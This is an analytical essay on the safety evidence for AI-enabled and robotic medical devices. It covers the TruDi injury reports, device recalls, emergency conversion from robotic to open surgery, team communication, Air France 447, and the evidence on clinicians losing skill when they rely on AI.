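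Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside a patient's head. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one of the main vessels that supply the brain.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, each to widen a sinus opening with a balloon. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed TruDi. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

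Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Integra is right about the limits of the reports, which the FDA says cannot establish blame. But the reports would look much the same if the software had caused the injuries, so they cannot rule that out either.

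Better evidence has been hard to obtain. Before suing, Ralph asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath. According to a state appeals court opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The lawyer also said that the company monitoring Ralph's nerves during surgery had indicated that everything seemed to be working properly. If this is accurate, no one in the room had any warning. The trial judge granted the request, but the appeals court overturned the order because Ralph had not shown why she needed the testimony before suing. Disclosure was still a problem in February 2026, when *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on a federal case in Fort Worth over AI-guided surgical tools.

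### What a before-and-after count can show

Reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, or from about 2.7 a year to at least 25, roughly a ninefold increase. Reuters gives no figure for the number of operations, so we can't tell whether reports per operation rose. That rate would be unchanged if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often in the later period, but would have tripled if they used it only three times as often.

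One injury was reported before the change and at least ten were reported after it. That increase would be surprising if use of TruDi stayed flat, but not if yearly use tripled after the change. These estimates assume that the risk per operation never changed, that the injuries were independent and that there were exactly 11. If surgeons used TruDi equally often every year, four-sevenths of all operations would fall in the later period, and the chance of at least ten injuries falling in that period would be about 2%. If yearly use tripled, the later period would contain 80% of the operations, and the chance would be about 32%.

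Growth in use less easily explains the rise in malfunction reports, because use would have had to grow about ninefold. But malfunction reports also depend more on people's willingness to file them, and publicity may have raised their number, as it probably did for da Vinci in 2013.

Even a proven rise in the rate would not show that AI was responsible. According to Reuters, TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. TruDi finds the tip of the instrument separately, using magnetic tracking and registration, and was already doing so before 2021. A wrong position on the screen is therefore not in itself a sign of an AI error. The update could still have introduced a bug into the tracking, or a badly drawn path could have misled a surgeon.

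TruDi also had tracking problems unrelated to AI. In March 2019, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration problems made the screen show their tips at the wrong angle, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction*, a copy of the FDA's recall record. In November 2021, soon after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled another 1,543 suction instruments for incorrect calibration. According to the recall notice, reproduced by RegDataLab (2021), a surgeon who did not detect the error could damage the carotid artery or the optic nerve, or cause a leak of the fluid around the brain. These injuries overlap closely with those in the later reports. Calibration errors from the same period are therefore another possible explanation, although the overlap does not show that the recalled instruments caused any of the reported injuries.

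TruDi kept changing after that. The FDA (2022) cleared a new shaver blade for it, and 510kDatabase's *K231862* lists the clearance of a third version of the whole system in July 2023. Two months later, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent issued a recall covering the use of certain curettes (scraping instruments) with systems running an update to version 2.3.1 of the software. The period "after AI" therefore covers several combinations of software and instruments.

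The manufacturer could probably settle much of this by publishing the number of operations performed with each software version and whether the AI features were on when each injury occurred. Comparing hospitals that had installed the update with those that had not, over the same months, would also help, since growth in use and publicity would affect both groups.

### Recalls of AI devices

Reuters also looked beyond TruDi and found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and that some of the other reports involved the display of data. The company also says that its AI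 greatly reduced false alerts while keeping the true ones. Fewer false alerts help the staff who have to answer them, but when the AI wrongly removes a true alert, staff get no sign that anything was missed.

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than a report because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind most likely to occur without an alarm. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market.

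Lee and colleagues reached 182 by counting every pairing of a recall with a device, so one recall that covered five devices would count as five. The 43% is the share of these recalls that came in a device's first year. It does not mean that 43% of AI devices are recalled in their first year, or that AI devices are recalled twice as often as others. Most of the devices (96.6%) had no recall in their first year, so the 79 early recalls came from roughly 30 devices.

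Recalls are probably concentrated early partly because many of the devices are new. The FDA's list had fewer than 700 devices in 2023, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), so more than a quarter of the 950 had been available for less than two years and could only have had early recalls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the short follow-up, and the study they used for comparison covers devices from 2008 to 2017.

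They suspect that inadequate testing is part of the cause. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer must show that its product is similar enough to one already on sale but does not have to test it prospectively on patients. The earlier product does not have to contain any AI. In the study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

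*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, only partly supports this. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but most of that gap disappeared when the study accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

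Hardware made a larger difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of those that were only software. So a recall of an "AI device" may concern a cable or a casing rather than the algorithm. Errors in pure software may also be harder to notice, or companies may correct them with updates that never count as recalls, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of their data.

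Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a hospital that relied on these databases would have had no early warning for about half of the devices.

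## What goes wrong when people must take over from the machine?

When a navigation screen shows the wrong position, the surgical team has no sign that anything is wrong. When a robot stops, or a patient bleeds faster than the robot's instruments can manage, everyone knows there is a problem, but the team has to continue by hand while the machine is still attached to the patient. Bainbridge expected takeovers to be hard because they come suddenly and usually at a bad moment. A surgical team may have too little time, misread the machine's state, or not know who is in charge. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, practice can save time, but it won't help a team that is practising the wrong response.

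### From the console to the open wound

In an emergency conversion, the team must first detach the robot from the patient quickly, a step called emergency undocking. Hospitals have no widely adopted procedure for this. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) tried to assemble one from the views of 52 people in ten countries, most of them surgeons who use robots. The panel responded anonymously to statements in four rounds, and the researchers reworded those that drew objections. Thirty-seven statements reached the required 80% agreement.

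Somebody first has to recognise the emergency. The console surgeon has the best view of a torn vessel but sees only what the camera shows. The anaesthetist may notice falling blood pressure before anyone sees blood, and the bedside team may be the first to see an arm malfunction. Anyone else who notices a problem has to tell the surgeon, who decides whether to stop.

The panel agreed unanimously that the surgeon should announce the undocking aloud. The surgeon should say whether all the arms must come off or only some, and the rest of the team should confirm that they have heard and stop anything inessential. If one of the robot's instruments is holding a bleeding vessel closed, the surgeon should name that arm, and the team should repeat aloud which arm to leave alone.

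To remove the instruments, the surgeon first straightens their tips and releases any tissue they are holding, because closed jaws could tear it. If the robot has failed with an instrument's jaws shut, someone at the bedside has to open them by hand with a hexagonal key from the sterile set. The assistant withdraws the instruments and detaches the arms from the cannulas. A circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, then drives the robot's cart away from the table.

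The robotic arm controlling the bleeding has to stay in place until the team can control it another way. An early version of this rule required the team to insert a new port for a keyhole instrument before removing the arm, but only two-thirds of the panel agreed. Several members said that in practice the arm usually stays until a surgeon has opened the abdomen and can reach the vessel directly. So a surgeon may have to open the patient with part of the robot still in the way.

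Meanwhile, the console surgeon has to put on a sterile gown and gloves. The panel wanted staff to have these ready from the first attempt to control the bleeding, and would let the surgeon skip a full scrub if the patient could not wait. It also agreed unanimously that a suitably trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon arrives. If the patient's heart has stopped, or nobody can control the bleeding, staff remove all the instruments at once and the anaesthetist leads the resuscitation.

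Some of these steps depend on details of the machine people rarely need to know. *Standardising robotic system setup*, another expert consensus, warns that the cart will not drive away while any arm is attached to a cannula, even if the cannula is already out of the patient. This lock is a sensible precaution, but a nurse who doesn't know about it won't know why the cart won't move. In a power failure, the nurse also has to know about the manual drive lever.

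Neither panel settled who should do what. Ryan and colleagues postponed three statements about dividing tasks between the assistant and the scrub nurse, and the setup panel could not agree that teams should assign emergency roles in the briefing before an operation. Nobody on Ryan and colleagues' panel worked primarily as a scrub or circulating nurse, although the rules make circulating staff responsible for moving the cart. A third of the members had never experienced an emergency undocking, and seven did not know whether their own unit had a protocol for one. The panel voted on individual statements but never on their order, which matters a great deal in an emergency. Ryan and colleagues therefore advise hospitals not to adopt the procedure until someone has tested it.

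### Where the time goes

Few staff get much practice in real emergencies. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a survey at a Brazilian hospital, found that seven of 25 nursing staff had encountered an emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures and system instability. Some of them may have been describing the same event. Most timings of emergency undocking come from simulations.

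Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, had six complete operating teams begin a lung operation on a mannequin fitted with a pig's heart and lungs. The surgeon then deliberately cut the pulmonary artery. After the decision to convert to open surgery, surgeons took 90 to 193 seconds to be scrubbed and ready at the bedside. Teams took 89 to 266 seconds between removing the first instrument and the last, and 31 to 214 seconds to detach and stow the robot's arms.

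Four of the teams had trained two weeks earlier, either in a simulator or with an interactive video lesson. They completed 99% of 25 critical steps, compared with 90% for the two untrained teams. Surgeons took about 132 seconds to reach the bedside in both groups. On average, the trained teams took longer to remove the instruments (243 seconds compared with 161) but less time to detach the arms (42 seconds compared with 130). One slow team accounts for most of the gap in detaching the arms. None of the time differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six teams and three surgeons.

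Speed can also be misleading. The team that removed its instruments fastest, in 89 seconds, was untrained and failed to keep pressure on the bleeding artery as it worked. It was also the slowest to detach the arms, and its members got in one another's way. A hospital that judged its drills only by time might have praised this team for removing the instruments quickly and overlooked the dangerous lapse in pressure on the artery.

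Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, simulated a cardiac arrest three times with each of six teams in Dresden. The first run was a surprise. The second came later the same day, after the teams had been debriefed and shown a flowchart. The third was another surprise three to five months later, with some changes in the teams.

| Average time in seconds | First run | Second run | Third run |
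|---|---|---|---|
| From the arrest to the start of undocking | 18.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Undocking | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| From the arrest to the first chest compression | 58.2 | 46.8 | 31.8 |

Chest compressions began 26 seconds sooner in the third run than in the first. Undocking was no faster, but the teams lost less time before and after it. In the first run, one team took 44 seconds to start compressions after freeing the patient from the robot. The room lights are normally off during robotic surgery, and the number of teams that switched them on rose from two of six in the first run to all six in the third.

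Teams began compressions at about the same time with both robots, although they took an average of 21 seconds to undock a da Vinci and 41 to undock Medtronic's Hugo. In five of the nine Hugo runs, someone started compressions after the instruments were out but while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues decided against making this a rule, because it is easier to see that a robot is fully detached than to be sure that no instrument remains inside the patient.

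The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the same scenario or from ordinary experience between runs. Drills may shorten undocking more for teams that start out slower. Hübler and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which undocking time fell from 86 to 25 seconds and from about 110 to 40. They also cite evidence that survival after cardiac arrest is 17.1% when resuscitation begins within two minutes, compared with 14.7% otherwise. Every team in Dresden met that limit, and the slowest took 106 seconds. The main benefit of drills may therefore be to prevent an occasional very long delay, and a study of six experienced teams was unlikely to include one.

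Longer practice seems to help with full conversions too. Zattoni, Guttilla and colleagues (2015), in *The value of open conversion simulations during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, ran 20 simulated emergencies with one team over eight months. By the end, the team made no errors and took 55.2% less time. According to Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, 70% of the errors in these drills involved a lack of order in the tasks, and slower conversions tended to have more errors. The team also rearranged the room and defined roles more clearly during those months, so practice alone may not explain the improvement.

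### Talking to a surgeon who cannot see the room

In an open operation, a surgeon can hold out a hand for an instrument and see the nurse reach for it, but a surgeon at a robotic console is several steps away, looking into a viewer, and can't see whether anyone has responded. *Human factors in robotic assisted surgery* (Catchpole, Bisantz and colleagues, 2019) reviewed observational studies of real teams working this way. Observers of 89 operations counted flow disruptions, meaning events that interrupt the normal progress of the work, and found an average of 9.6 an hour. Nearly 60% of the communication disruptions were messages repeated because the listener had not heard or the speaker could not tell whether they had.

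Experience seemed to help. Surgeons who had performed more than 700 robotic operations had about eight disruptions an hour, while those with fewer than 250 had about 13. Catchpole and colleagues doubt that hand skills explain the difference and suggest that experienced surgeons are better at preparing and directing their teams. The experienced surgeons may also have known their colleagues better, but the studies did not measure this.

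Sutkin, Steele and Brommelsiek (2024), in *Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room*, recorded 687 failed messages in 78 operations, or 3.2 an hour. Two-thirds happened because people were busy with other tasks, and about a tenth because of noise, some of it from the robot's cart. About a fifth came at a critical moment. Nearly all caused a delay, and some led to near misses.

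Surgeons who were not heard often leaned out of the console to repeat themselves. *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room* (Simonson, Corpin and Steele, 2025) found the same habit in 75 operations. This works, but a da Vinci's instruments stop when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. A surgeon trying to control a bleeding vessel may therefore have to stop working to be heard.

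Separation can also improve communication. In a British study that Catchpole and colleagues describe, surgeons gave fuller instructions and addressed people by name more often in robotic operations than in laparoscopic ones. Some surgeons thought this improved coordination. In another study, surgeons used the camera as a pointer, centring or enlarging the part of the picture where they wanted the assistant to work. These habits partly replace the glances and gestures that the console prevents, but a team has to learn them.

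It is much less clear how often disruptions harm patients. In *Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes*, Koch, Quartucci and colleagues (2023) observed 61 robotic prostate removals at a German hospital and counted 20.5 disruptions an hour. More than half were things like small talk, phone calls and opening doors, and the observers rated only three of the 4,027 as a high risk to the patient. Koch and colleagues found no link between disruptions and complications, but only two patients had complications during surgery and five afterwards, so the study could have detected only a very strong link. Equipment problems were associated with a higher workload for the staff.

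The German rate is about twice the American one, but German teams may not have had twice as many problems. Nyein, Canady and colleagues (2025), in *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, found that studies of disruptions sort them in different ways and often don't define their categories. Catchpole and colleagues add that no one has directly compared the rates in robotic and ordinary surgery. The evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how messages fail than for judging whether they fail more often with a robot.

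A failed message usually delays a routine operation by a minute or two, but in an emergency it can leave the team without a decision. In *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025) analysed discussions among six Danish teams that had just dealt with simulated massive bleeding. In one simulation, the console surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to convert, and nobody answered. A nurse on that team explained that people get so absorbed in their own tasks that they forget to reply.

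The assistant surgeon often had to relay messages between the console surgeon and the anaesthetic staff while still working at the bedside. Both anaesthetists in the study were reluctant to believe a console surgeon who said the bleeding had stopped, since blood could be collecting outside the camera's view. Several participants assumed that the console surgeon was in charge, but some console surgeons were uncomfortable leading the team. One found it frustrating to be unable to help while others removed the robot.

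All the teams had a flowchart of everyone's tasks. Some less experienced members said it helped but also slowed them down, because they mentally went through everyone's tasks before starting their own. A short card for each person might work better in the first minute, and teams could keep the full chart for training.

### Report 2240665

A team can also have enough time and still handle a takeover badly. In the heart or chest operation described earlier (MAUDE report 2240665), the robot stopped for good and the surgeon carried on with a hand-held camera instead of converting. The patient was injured after a very long operation in which carbon dioxide, the gas holding the body cavity open, escaped.

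Alemzadeh and colleagues argue from this case that accidents often have no single root cause. They list the failed component, the error that stopped the robot, inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures, and "possibly ineffective decisions" by the people in the room. None of these alone would normally injure a patient. Few of the system errors reported in their study involved an injury, and in most cases the team converted to a non-robotic technique. Poor emergency training does no harm if nothing fails. Even holding the camera by hand might be sensible for a few minutes, to finish a stitch, say, or find a bleeding vessel.

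The harm came from how the factors combined. The failure put the team in a situation it had not prepared for, and the decision to carry on gave the gas time to escape. The lack of training would have stayed hidden if the component had worked. A team that had rehearsed this kind of failure might have converted to open surgery early, and the failure would have been only an inconvenience. But opening a patient's chest has serious risks of its own, and the published account can't show that an early conversion would have gone well.

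The robot had clearly signalled that it could not continue, but an alarm is of limited use if the team has not decided beforehand how to respond. Alemzadeh and colleagues also found teams that had connected cables incorrectly, skipped checks before surgery or exchanged instruments wrongly. Better troubleshooting could prevent some of these problems from leading to a conversion. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 31 surgeons and trainees, found that a checklist cut the time needed to resolve one complex simulated fault by 43%. Such a checklist should also specify when to stop troubleshooting and convert, or it might encourage the kind of persistence that went wrong here.

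### When the surgeon is in another country

Most plans for emergency conversion assume that the console surgeon can walk to the table. ABC News reported that in June 2025 Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Luanda, Angola, about 11,000 kilometres away. Members of his team were with the patient in case something went wrong.

Distance causes a delay that engineering cannot remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the picture from Luanda would take at least 0.055 seconds to reach Orlando, and the surgeon's response would take as long to return. If an instrument were moving at 20 millimetres a second when it touched an artery, it would travel another 2.2 millimetres before any command to stop could arrive. Human reaction time, video processing and a less direct cable route would all lengthen the delay. A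 surgeon can compensate for a steady delay by moving more slowly, but an unpredictable one is harder to manage.

If the link to the surgeon's console fails, it is usually safest for the robot to hold still, but its instruments may be gripping tissue or holding a vessel closed at the time. Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed almost unanimously that the bedside team should not start removing instruments until the console surgeon explicitly tells them to. This is a good rule when the surgeon is in the same room, but if the link fails, the instruction may never come. The study did not cover who should take over when a designated person is unavailable.

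A remote operation needs someone at the bedside who has the skill to open the patient and the authority to do so without asking. The team should agree before the operation how long to wait for a lost connection to return and who takes charge if it does not. A second console nearby would let a local surgeon continue with the robot, unless the robot itself had failed.

This requirement limits the benefit of remote surgery, because the places with the fewest specialists are also likely to have the fewest people who can take over. However, the local surgeon might not need the specialist's full skill. Someone who couldn't remove a prostate well might still control the bleeding, close the wound and arrange a transfer. But surgeons who rely on robots might not keep even their basic open skills.

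### Air France 447

In a well-documented aviation case, a team misunderstood its machine. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the readings were wrong for about a minute at most.

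The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Normally the flight computers would have prevented this, but they had switched to a mode without that protection when they lost reliable airspeed readings. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither pilot mentioned it.

The warning then became confusing, and the crew never identified the stall. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. But when the measured airspeed fell very low, the computers treated it as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the airspeed became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm and the wrong one seemed to stop it.

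It was also not always clear who was flying. The captain had left to rest a few minutes before the autopilot disconnected and came back about a minute and a half after it did. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had not explicitly divided their tasks. At one point, the second co-pilot announced that he was taking the controls, but the first took them back almost at once without saying so. The two control sticks on an Airbus do not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

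The flight recording ended four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, about as long as the slowest of Bludevich and colleagues' teams took to remove its instruments. Those teams knew what had happened and needed the time for a long list of physical tasks. The pilots could have lowered the nose in seconds if they had understood the situation, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to work out what was wrong. Drills that teach people to act faster would suit the surgical teams better than the pilots, who needed a clearer warning and practice in recognising a stall.

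Both groups could benefit from saying aloud who is in control and hearing someone confirm it. The surgical panel's rules for announcing an undocking apply this practice to the decision to stop, and following them takes a few seconds. The panel has not yet agreed on who should coordinate the steps that follow.

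## Do doctors lose the skill they need when the machine is off?

Emergency plans for robotic surgery depend on somebody in the room being able to finish the operation by hand. Drills can teach a team to get the robot out of the way quickly, but they don't show whether the surgeon who takes over is still good at open surgery. This worry is usually called deskilling. Experts may lose a skill they no longer use, and trainees may never acquire it. A new skill may also replace an old one, which is harmless if nobody needs the old one any more.

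The best measurements of experts' skill come from colonoscopy, where some doctors work with AI one day and without it the next, and their results are easy to count.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with fewer cancers later. Detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks possible growths. The software seems to help while it is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it.

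*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres began using the software in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on. The comparison covered 795 colonoscopies from the three months before and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of −6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6).

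If AI caused the whole fall in detection, about one patient in 17 went home with adenomas that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. Most of these were probably small. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found cancer in eight patients after the change and in six before it.

But AI may not have caused the fall. The date determined which later patients had AI, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that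 the extra work alone might have lowered detection. The study has no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, so it can't show whether they were rushing. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

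The colonoscopies done *with* AI in the second period are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%, although this smaller gap could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have kept detection at least as high as before. A change in patients or workload could explain why both rates seem to have fallen. Alternatively, the doctors may have searched less carefully both with and without AI, and the software made up for only part of the difference.

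The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest drop. In UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this kind of pattern to mean that top performers are most at risk. But an unusually high rate over three months is partly luck and tends to fall afterwards anyway, which is called regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large drops at the better centres.

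Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A letter by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cites some evidence for how this could happen. In one experiment, endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the picture when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark the screen may search less actively when it is off. The result for the patient is the same whether the cause is a bad habit or a lost skill, but a reminder might correct a habit, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

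Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials might have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may have performed worse than usual without it. This is possible, but as Zhou points out, it depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating".

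### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reached the opposite conclusion in Japan. One centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds for three years. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of results measured against a target, which changes slope when performance changes. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving, while those who started lower neither improved nor declined.

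The doctors could have improved over the three years even though they were not beginners, and that improvement could have hidden a modest loss of skill caused by AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the result but noted that the study took place at a single centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the software among its authors.

The study also led to a dispute about whether AI distracts doctors from serious growths. Henry and East argued in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that it might, because the group without AI had higher rates of large adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those closest to cancer) and invasive cancers. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the figures for high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. But the counts were 79 and 72, in groups of the same size.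 The percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found. Doctors using AI find many more small growths, which lowers the share of serious ones even if doctors miss none.

Endoscopists found 31 cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 25. But the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook one that size, so more of the patients examined without AI probably had cancer to begin with, as Okumura's reply suggests. If so, the matching was imperfect, and unaided detection may have looked better than it was.

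Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a third design. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both this study and the Polish one, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps.)

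| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Use of AI | On some days | In half the rooms | In the middle phase only |
| Follow-up | 3 months | 3 years | Until each doctor finished the third phase |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after; inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

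Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a drop as large as Poland's is unlikely, but a slightly smaller one can't be ruled out. The inexperienced doctors had nearly two years of extra practice by the last phase, and three of them contributed 25 colonoscopies or fewer to it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This would reconcile the Norwegian and Polish results, but the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not get worse. The case for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary loss of attention remains possible, and only a trial that randomly assigns doctors to use AI or not, then tests them all without it, could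 settle the question.

### Which skills pilots kept

Airlines have worried about this for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while removing different kinds of automation. Without the autopilot, a pilot has to move the controls. Without the flight director, which displays the movements to make, the pilot has to work them out from the instruments. Without the flight management computer, the pilot has to keep track of where the aircraft is and where it should go next.

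The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet during arrivals they did not do significantly worse that way than with everything on. In one test, they did worse with partial automation than with none. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed 38% of the time with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 6% when they did everything themselves.

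The pilots did worse at navigating by radio beacons without the computer, which none of them had recently practised. All but one could still tune the beacon and set the course, but the pilots missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had trouble recognising faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Casner told Inside Science that it was "flat-out intellectual work" to keep a picture of the flight in one's head.

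With the autopilot on, the pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without either the autopilot or the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that following what the machine is doing may help pilots keep some skills even when they aren't touching the controls.

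If surgeons are like pilots, a veteran who has used the robot for ten years could probably still stitch a blood vessel by hand, but might struggle to remember the steps of an open operation or recognise anatomy from an unfamiliar angle. Although Bainbridge expected fine control to decay without use, these pilots mostly kept it. However, they averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and had all learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, while a surgeon who trained mainly on robots would not have comparable experience of open surgery.

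### Trainees who never get the practice

In open surgery, trainees learn by doing a little more of each operation as they improve. The surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so there is usually something for a trainee to do. A surgeon at a robotic console can control the camera and all the instruments alone, and letting a trainee take part means giving up the controls.

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), a study of surgical training, Matt Beane spent two years observing robotic and open surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. The usual way of learning worked well in open surgery but badly with the robot, because trainees had so little to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees in robotic surgery got "ten to twenty times less practice". Robots were scarcer then, so trainees may get more time at the console today.

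A small minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery anyway, mostly by bending the rules. In a talk transcribed by Amara, Beane said that they got involved in robotic surgery as early as medical school, spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings, and found ways to struggle through real operations with little supervision. Letting an inexperienced surgeon work almost unsupervised puts the patient at some risk. Beane also found that specialising early reduced trainees' general training, so those who learned the robot best may have been among the least prepared to work without it.

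Beane's main finding is about robotic skill, though, and a shortage of open-surgery skill is a separate problem. As operations move to the robot, trainees have fewer open ones to learn on. Hospitals could test trainees better with a simulated conversion to open surgery than by counting the open cases in their logbooks, because 20 planned open operations may not prepare anyone for a sudden conversion.

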